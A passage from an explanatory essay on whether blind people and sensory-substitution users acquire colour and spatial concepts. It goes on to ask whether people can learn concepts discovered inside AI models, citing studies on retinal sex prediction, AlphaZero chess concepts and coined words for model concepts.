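The participants then answered similar questions about objects that the researchers had invented. Nobody could have told them about these objects, yet the two groups gave nearly identical answers. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), blind people understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour, as well as knowing that they are. Being able to generalise to new objects in this way distinguishes having a concept from knowing a list of facts.

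For real objects, though, the blind participants agreed much less with one another about colour than the sighted participants did, and they distinguished slightly less sharply between natural things and artefacts. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this line of work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did.

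Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various artefacts would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Both groups gave higher numbers for the objects whose makers would want them to be colourful, and the difference was equally large in both. One blind person explained that fairy-tale books are for children and "colors grab a kid's attention". A sighted person said the ones at home were colourful.

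Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people reason about an object's colour from its maker's intentions. The blind participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with how useful other people thought colour would be for each object. But the participants explained their estimates only after giving them, so some may have made up the reasoning afterwards. They may also have heard people call fairy-tale books colourful. An early version of the language model GPT-4, trained only on text, gave similar answers, so ordinary language evidently contains much of the information.

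People can acquire even odd associations this way. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early life say so too, though less strongly.

### Two kinds of colour knowledge in the brain

*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared brain activity in sighted people and people blind from birth or early life while they used their knowledge of objects' colours. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe represented this knowledge in both groups, but the visual cortex did so only in the sighted group. Since blind people can learn about colour only from language and reasoning, Wang and colleagues conclude that the brain has two forms of knowledge, one from the senses and one from language and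 thought, and that sighted people have both.

In sighted people, vision and language seem to work together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, studied 33 people who had had strokes. Those with more damage to the fibres connecting the visual cortex with the language region had weaker traces of colour knowledge in the visual cortex, and did worse on tests of what colours things are. Strokes rarely damage only one thing, but the researchers took account of several other possible causes. Language can't be essential to this knowledge in every animal, though, because Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found knowledge of objects' colours in monkeys' brains.

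People born blind don't treat visual words as merely abstract. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans of blind people as they processed words such as "rainbow" and "red". Their brains responded differently to "rainbow" than to abstract words such as "freedom" or to "rain", which blind people can feel and hear. Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (*Making sense of how the blind ‘see’ color*, 2019) that blind and sighted people's knowledge of such things is similar in some ways but different in important ones.

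In some ways, a blind person's knowledge of red resembles a physicist's knowledge of quarks. Physicists have a very good concept of a quark without ever having seen one. But quarks don't look like anything, so physicists aren't missing anything that somebody else has, whereas a blind person does seem to be missing something about red. The brain scans can't show whether what is missing is part of the concept, because a sighted person could store the same concept in two places in the brain.

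### Does a concept need its percept?

Many empiricist philosophers and psychologists hold that we build concepts out of sensations and movements. On this view, the concept of running is partly an image of someone running, and a person who has never seen colour lacks part of the concept of red. The opposing view is that a concept consists of its relations to other things, such as what causes it and what it resembles, so anyone who has learned these relations, by any route, has the concept.

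The answers about invented objects are the best evidence for the second view. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, blind people also know that colours form a circle in which red is closer to orange than to green.

The evidence for the empiricist view is that blind people use colour differently from sighted people even when they know what colour things are. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged how similar everyday objects were. Blind people, including those who could correctly say that bananas are yellow, took colour into account less than sighted people did. Blind and sighted people also disagree about finer points of appearance. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the two groups agreed less about how alike two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than about how alike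 two places are.

These differences may have more to do with how much people know and what they care about than with what their concepts are made of. A person who can't see colour has little reason to sort fruit by it. Sighted people in industrial societies judge birds largely by their looks, while bird experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour. Nobody yet knows whether blind and sighted ornithologists would judge birds the same way.

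Locke did not separate two claims about blind people. One was that they could not grasp what sort of thing a colour is, and Kelli's case alone shows that this is wrong. The other was that they could not know what yellow looks like, which none of these experiments tests. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar point in 1982 with an imaginary scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Most people feel that Mary would learn something on first seeing a ripe tomato.

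A concept of how red relates to objects and other colours is different from a concept of what red looks like. Someone with the first knows that ripe tomatoes are red, that red is near orange, and that two stop signs will match. Someone with the second can also recognise red on sight and imagine whether a red scarf would go with a brown coat. Evidence from blind people shows that language can supply most of the first concept, but the concept of what red looks like seems to need the percept almost by definition.

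A device can blur the line between gaining a new concept and gaining new access to an old one. A blind user of EyeMusic can tell a red apple from a green one by which instrument plays, without asking anyone. They can then sort new things by colour, which language alone would not let them do, but they have learned to recognise how red sounds. Whether they also learn how red looks depends on whether the deference view is right, and the evidence for that view is weak.

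### Perspective, shadows and north

Some concepts might be new to device users in a more ordinary way. Users of the TVSS described it as quite new to them that objects look smaller with distance, disappear behind other objects and cast shadows, none of which we feel when we touch a cup.

In the best-documented case, the evidence suggests that a blind psychologist did not gain a new concept from his "aha" experience with the TVSS. He had long taught students the rule that things look bigger as they come closer, and he could presumably already use it to answer questions about objects he had never encountered. He gained a percept of something he had known only as a rule, and perhaps more confidence in the rule.

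Other users may not have known the rules, but they could have worked them out from familiar experience. Someone who points at both ends of a table while backing away will find their arms coming closer together, an effect of perspective they can feel without sight. A person who walks past a tall building on a sunny day feels the warmth stop and start again, much as the light does. Occlusion (one thing hiding another) is like reaching for a plate and finding a jug in the way. A verbal explanation could have built on such experiences, but no experiment has compared device users with blind people who received only a good explanation.

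The belt is a slightly better candidate. Its wearers had the concept of north all along, but few people think about north indoors or on the way to the shops. Most of the sighted wearers came to feel that streets and buildings had a direction of their own, and this way of sorting places was arguably new to them. The blind man who already navigated by the sun's warmth reported no such change, which suggests that the others were learning a habit he had already acquired without a device. Such a habit can be very valuable, and may lead people to notice things they would otherwise miss, but it applies a concept they already had.

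These studies are also unlikely to show a device leading someone to a concept that nobody had taught them, even if a device could do that. Engineers built the camera devices to convey what sighted people see, and the trainers already have words for all of it. When a user comes across a shadow, a trainer can say what it is.

### Slicing a solid by touch

If some spatial concepts depend on sight, people born blind should have trouble with them even when they can touch everything relevant. Gori, Di Gaudio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* by asking people what shape cutting through a solid would produce. For example, a straight cut across a cylinder gives a circle, and a slanted cut gives an oval.

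The participants were 11 people blind from early life, eight who had lost their sight between the ages of 6 and 40, five with low vision, and 13 sighted people. None of them could see the objects during the test. For each of ten solids, about 10 cm across with a flat plate marking the cut, they felt the solid and then four thin shapes, one after another. They then chose the shape that matched the cross-section, with no time limit.

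Based on the odds that Gori and colleagues report, a typical sighted person got about 70 per cent right, a person with low vision 69 per cent, and a person who had gone blind later 58 per cent. Someone blind from early life got about 28 per cent, hardly better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The gap between the early-blind and sighted groups remained when the researchers compared seven people of similar ages from each group.

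This is a large difference for something people can learn entirely by touch. People born blind know the shapes of things. In *Nonvisual and visual object shape representations in occipitotemporal cortex*, Peelen, He and colleagues (2014) found that they judged how alike 33 familiar objects were in shape almost exactly as sighted people did. Gori and colleagues therefore think the difficulty lies in mentally transforming shapes. They suggest that vision normally calibrates touch in early childhood, and that people who never had this calibration find it harder to relate a solid to a plane that cuts through it.

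Schooling could also explain much of the gap. Sighted children see diagrams of cones and cubes for years, and most of the late-blind group could still see when they were at school. Gori and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it less likely, partly because a group that did well enough included one person who lost their sight at six, and partly because young sighted children got better at such problems when they could see and touch the solids. But we can't infer from either point how blind children would do if they had as many lessons with solids they could take apart.

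All 11 people in the early-blind group also passed the practice trial, in which they had to find the cross-section of a ball. They seem to have understood what a cross-section is, at least in the easiest case, but to have been unable to work out most of the others. If having a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, they had this one only in part.

The result gives the empiricist limited support. The late-blind people did the task, some of them decades after losing their sight, and the number of years they had been blind made no detectable difference. If vision matters here, it is probably because it helped them learn how solids and flat shapes are related, not because they need to picture each slice.

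## What does this imply for understanding the concepts inside AI models?

A trainer can explain a shadow to a device user, but nobody can yet explain some of the patterns that AI models use. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people have yet to understand the general idea behind the move.

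A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers often call a pattern in these activations a concept if, roughly, it sorts inputs in a regular way and affects the output. This is a looser sense of the word than the one used so far. Whether a person could learn to sort things the same way and reason with the result is a separate question, and sensory substitution can be taken to support either answer.

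### Two arguments from the devices

The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. Adults can learn to use information that reaches them through an unfamiliar channel, even in cases that are new to them.
2. They can do this because an engineer has recoded the information into a form that a working sense can take in.
3. An engineer can recode the patterns inside an AI model in the same way.
4. So adults can learn a model's concepts, given a good code and enough training.

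Port, Kim and Patel (2020) come close to stating this implication in *Deep Sensory Substitution*, where they present their device as a way for brains to receive "arbitrary input from artificial neural networks". In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue more generally that scientists can learn from models by combining causal reasoning with methods for explaining what models do.

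There is good evidence that adults can learn an unfamiliar sensory channel. Users of The vOICe can apply its code to new images, and people can learn a new cue to distance within hours, though they merge it only partly with what they see. Engineers can also recode anything in a model as a signal people can sense. For example, a program could read one number from a network's activations and play a higher tone when the number is larger.

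Users of sensory substitution devices need the recoding, but it doesn't fully explain their success, because they also get a lot of help from what they already know. Someone who feels a patch of stimulation growing on their back can reach out and touch the approaching object, and they usually have a trainer who can explain the code. A person listening to a tone that follows a network's activations has no object to touch and no teacher, so they would learn to hear the signal without knowing what it represented.

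The doubtful argument starts from the same evidence:

1. The devices convey things that people already understand, such as shape, distance and direction.
2. So they show that adults can learn a new route to a familiar concept, not that adults can learn an unfamiliar one.
3. Some concepts in AI models have no human counterpart.
4. So the devices give us no reason to think that people could learn those concepts.

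The account of the devices seems right, since even the users who were struck by perspective or shadows could have built on similar experiences from touch. It is less clear that models contain concepts with no human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines divide up the world differently.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple detectors to tell from its activations whether a position involved a human concept, such as control of the centre. The detectors were right 70 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent of the time by layer 15 of 18. The researchers conclude that the layers behind the strongest play use increasingly "alien" representations.

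But a human concept can fade from a network without an alien one replacing it. The last layers have to choose a move, so they may keep little more than how good each move is, which is also a human concept. Part of the apparent fading may also come from the detectors. One kind used all of a layer's activations at once and so had the most information, but it did worst on all six concepts, probably because there were too few labelled positions to train it.

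The doubtful argument also leaves out the most common case, a new concept made of familiar parts. Most of what we learn at school is like this, as is a blind person's concept of a shadow. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough. If so, people could learn many of a model's concepts from a good explanation, without a device. The argument is strongest for concepts that people can't build from anything they know, and these would be very hard to identify.

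### Sounds designed by a neural network

In two early projects, a neural network designed the sounds for a sensory substitution device. For the master's thesis *Autoencoding sensory substitution*, Tóth (2019) trained a network with two halves. One half turned an outline image into settings for a sound, such as its pitch, loudness and direction, and the other redrew the image from those settings. Training reduced the difference between the original and redrawn images, so the network arrived at a code suited to the images it was likely to receive. The vOICe, by contrast, has a sound for every possible arrangement of pixels, including many that nobody will ever see. Tóth hoped that a more specialised code would allow shorter sounds.

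The code came only partly from the network, because Tóth added penalties that pushed it towards high pitches for things high in the image and sounds from the left for things on the left.

Tóth was the only participant, and had avoided seeing which sounds went with which images. After five days in a blindfold and about five hours of practice, Tóth needed significantly fewer guesses than chance would predict to say which of five hand postures the camera was showing. In a second test, after two hours of practice, Tóth had to identify and pick up an object from a table, either a beer can or a gear. Tóth named the right object 73 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent when listening to a code designed for hands. The published statistics imply 40 attempts with each code. Someone guessing would do as well as Tóth did with the proper code in about one of every 300 runs of the test.

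So within hours, one motivated person learned a network's code well enough to use it. Tóth did not test The vOICe on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether the new code is easier. The second half of the network worked from the settings rather than the sound itself, so nothing guaranteed that people could hear the differences the code relied on. Tóth built versions that included a simulation of human hearing, but they could not redraw the fingers.

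Port and colleagues began with an existing network that turns each photograph of a face into 128 numbers, which are more similar for two photographs of the same person than for photographs of different people. They then trained a second network to turn each set of numbers into about a second of speech-like noise. The more two faces' numbers differed, the more their sounds had to differ.

Twenty-one people, with no training, each heard three reference sounds made from photographs of three different people, then matched eight more sounds to the reference each most resembled. Guessing would get 33 per cent right. People who heard sounds from either version of the system got 67 per cent right, and those who heard sounds from a network trained without the rule about distances got 57 per cent. With six to nine people per version, that difference could easily be due to chance. Port and colleagues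 had also discarded about two-thirds of the tests they generated, because the first network did not separate the three faces cleanly.

The sounds contained much more information than people picked up. When a computer assigned each sound to the nearest identity, it agreed with the original face numbers up to 99 per cent of the time, even though it had many more than three identities to choose from. People might pick up more of this information with practice.

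The participants never saw the faces. They could hear which sounds were alike, based on a network's measure of likeness, but they could not tell that this stood for a likeness between people. The hopeful argument has the same gap. In Tóth's tests the meaning was clear, but only because hands and beer cans were familiar.

### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Neural networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of their retina, which eye doctors do not learn to do. One network, trained on about 1.8 million images, reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means that, given one image from a man and one from a woman, it would give the man's image the higher score for maleness about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

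In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network on only about 3,300 retinal photographs to find out how male and female retinas differ. The network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They mapped which parts of each photograph most affected its output, and used the network to alter photographs so that it rated them as more male or more female. The "more male" versions gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

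The researchers wrote 14 measurable hypotheses from these pictures. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up again on another 400. Men's retinas had longer vessels with more branches and more branching points, the vessels covered more of one quadrant of the retina, and the ring around the optic disc was darker.

They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before and after the training, everyone tried to pick the male image in each of 100 pairs.

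| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Because the task used pairs, these percentages can be compared directly with an AUC, and people ended up level with the network's lower score. Delavari and colleagues think these people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. Medical experience gave no advantage. The researchers compare this with a classic study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices did as well as professionals once they were told which feature to look for, so the hard part seems to be finding the feature.

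However, the five features don't seem informative enough to explain the result. In the 400 images, the sexes differed on each feature by only 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If a feature follows a bell curve in both sexes, with means *d* standard deviations apart, someone who judges pairs perfectly by that feature will be right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 55 to 58 per cent for each feature. Someone who combined all five perfectly would reach 65 per cent if the features were independent, but three of them mostly measure the size of the vessel network, so about 62 per cent is more realistic.

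People still got 66 per cent by eye. They may have noticed other differences during the 50 practice pairs, when they learned the right answer each time, or the test images may have been easier than the 400. A group given the practice without the explanation would have shown how much the network's clues contributed.

The study is encouraging, but it isn't clear that anyone learned a concept from the network. The ophthalmologists already knew what a vessel and a dark ring were. The network showed the researchers where to look, and they supplied the ideas and measurements. They also did not test whether the network relied on the five features.

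Networks trained on far more images must be using much more information. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later retinal study, reports that the features behind the best predictions remain elusive. Ipek Oruc, who led the training study, says in an account by the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that further differences have yet to be discovered. Her group has since applied the approach to 2,967 images to ask whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, looks different in men and women (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*).

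### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In the retinal study, people knew from the start that the network was sorting images by sex. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that nobody had specified in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. Its network evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible sequences of moves.

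They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which one can write as a list of numbers, *v*. Multiplying each number in *v* by the matching activation and adding up the results gives a position's score on the concept, written *v* · *z*. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had explored and rejected. They then solved this problem:

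minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … so that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ for every pair

Here *z*⁺ is the activations for a position in the preferred line, and *z*⁻ the activations at the same depth in a rejected line. The condition means that the preferred line never scores lower on the concept. Keeping the sum small sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. (A working version also needs a minimum gap between the scores, or a *v* made entirely of zeros would do.)

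Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter kept concepts that were easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, and removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 18 candidates in 1,000 passed both.

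Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those positions, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, but the number of puzzles implies these counts:

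| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Altogether, they went from 13 to 24 right answers out of 52. If we treat the answers as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. But nearly half of the improvement came from the player who started at zero, and without that player the change could easily be due to chance.

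The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved because the new positions were easier, or because they had learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues checked for this effect when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, by comparing it with a copy trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have been more informative than testing more concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025), describes the human study as preliminary and a proof of concept.

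In one example of what the players learned, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in an opening position. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then moved it back to the natural square. The pawn push weakened the protection of Black's king, so in one variation White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

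Schut and colleagues say that provoking a weakness in this way is not new to human play, but that the planned queen sacrifice may be. When they compared the concept with ones people had already labelled, it was most strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in how much weight it gives to familiar considerations, such as material and king safety. If so, the grandmasters were learning a new combination of old concepts, which we would expect people to be able to do.

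The evidence that the concepts were new to humans is also indirect. Positions from AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations in one late layer than positions from human games, with 8,269 independent directions compared with 7,857. But the network had trained on games like its own, so it would probably represent positions from those games in more detail. An idea can also be missing from a sample of human games even if players know it, because they rarely get to use it.

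So this study fits neither argument neatly. It goes further than the devices, because the material came from inside a model. But the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. That was a sensible way to start, but the results provide little evidence about the 98 per cent of candidates they removed, or about what an ordinary club player could learn.

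### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people will need new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. A good word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to use often, and people can combine it with other words. A new word also discourages us from assuming that a model's concept is the same as ours. If researchers find an activation that tends to rise with positive reviews and call it "sentiment", they may overlook the cases where it doesn't track sentiment.

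One objection is that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. The paper replies that models which surpass us will probably move further from our concepts. This doesn't quite follow because, as Schut and colleagues point out, a program can also beat us by calculating more with the same concepts.

So far, the words have mainly been used to control models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of a concept such as flattery or incorrect answers. Users can then put the word in a prompt to bring out the concept, and the model can describe the word's meaning in ordinary language. To check a description, the researchers replace the word with it in a prompt and see whether it has the same effect.

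Some descriptions passed this check although they made little sense. They contained what Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. A description that works on a model can therefore teach a person nothing, or something false, so finding out whether people have learned a concept requires testing them.

We could also avoid the problem by changing the model. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that reorganising a model's visual representations to match human ones can make it more helpful and reliable. This should also make the model easier to understand. But if the aim is to learn something people don't already know, the change might remove it.

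### Where learning from a model differs from learning a device

The studies gave learners very different conditions, which makes it hard to compare their results.

| Study | What people had to recognise | Could they explore? | Training | How they could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter acuity with The vOICe | Shapes | Yes, with a live camera | 73 hours on average | A trainer, or touch |
| Tóth | Hand postures, two objects | Yes, with a live camera | 2 to 5 hours | Being told, or touch |
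| Port and colleagues | Similar sounds | No | None | None |
| Delavari and colleagues | A patient's sex | No | 15 minutes | The patient's record |
| Schut and colleagues | AlphaZero's plans | No | 12 to 16 solved positions | AlphaZero's move |

The number of dimensions in a model matters less than one might expect, because a concept in Schut and colleagues' sense reduces them to one score. The AlphaZero layer that supplied most of the concepts has 16,384 activations for each position, but a single tone could convey the score, much as a north-pointing belt conveys a single direction. The difficulty is that the listener would have to work out which of a chess position's many features make the score go up, whereas people who learned a new cue to distance knew that it was about distance.

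Exploration would probably help people learn a model's concepts, as moving the camera helped users of the TVSS. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest letting chess players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. Exploration may not be essential, since Kim and Zatorre's participants learned The vOICe's code while sitting still, but they had a picture to match with every sound.

People in these studies trained far less than people do with the devices, for only 15 minutes or on a dozen examples. We could have concluded very little if they had learned nothing, and their modest gains don't show how far people could get. Someone who spent 70 hours on a model's concepts might learn much more, or might reach a limit early, as some users of tongue displays do.

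The most important difference may be whether learners can check what they have learned. A blind person who mistakes a cup for a telephone finds out on touching it, and a doctor can look up a patient's sex. If a model's concept has no label outside the model, learners can only compare their judgements with the model's activations. Agreement on new cases would show that they can predict the activations, but they might be using a different feature that usually occurs with the concept. The concept could also be a quirk of the training data, unless it helps with something outside the model.

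Learners also can't rely on a feeling of having understood. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns that AI tools can leave scientists believing that they understand more than they do. This may have happened to one of the grandmasters, who was studying a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind. The player found AlphaZero's first move without help, then studied the rest of the line, explained the plan clearly and added that it "seems convincing to me". On a new position for the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it.
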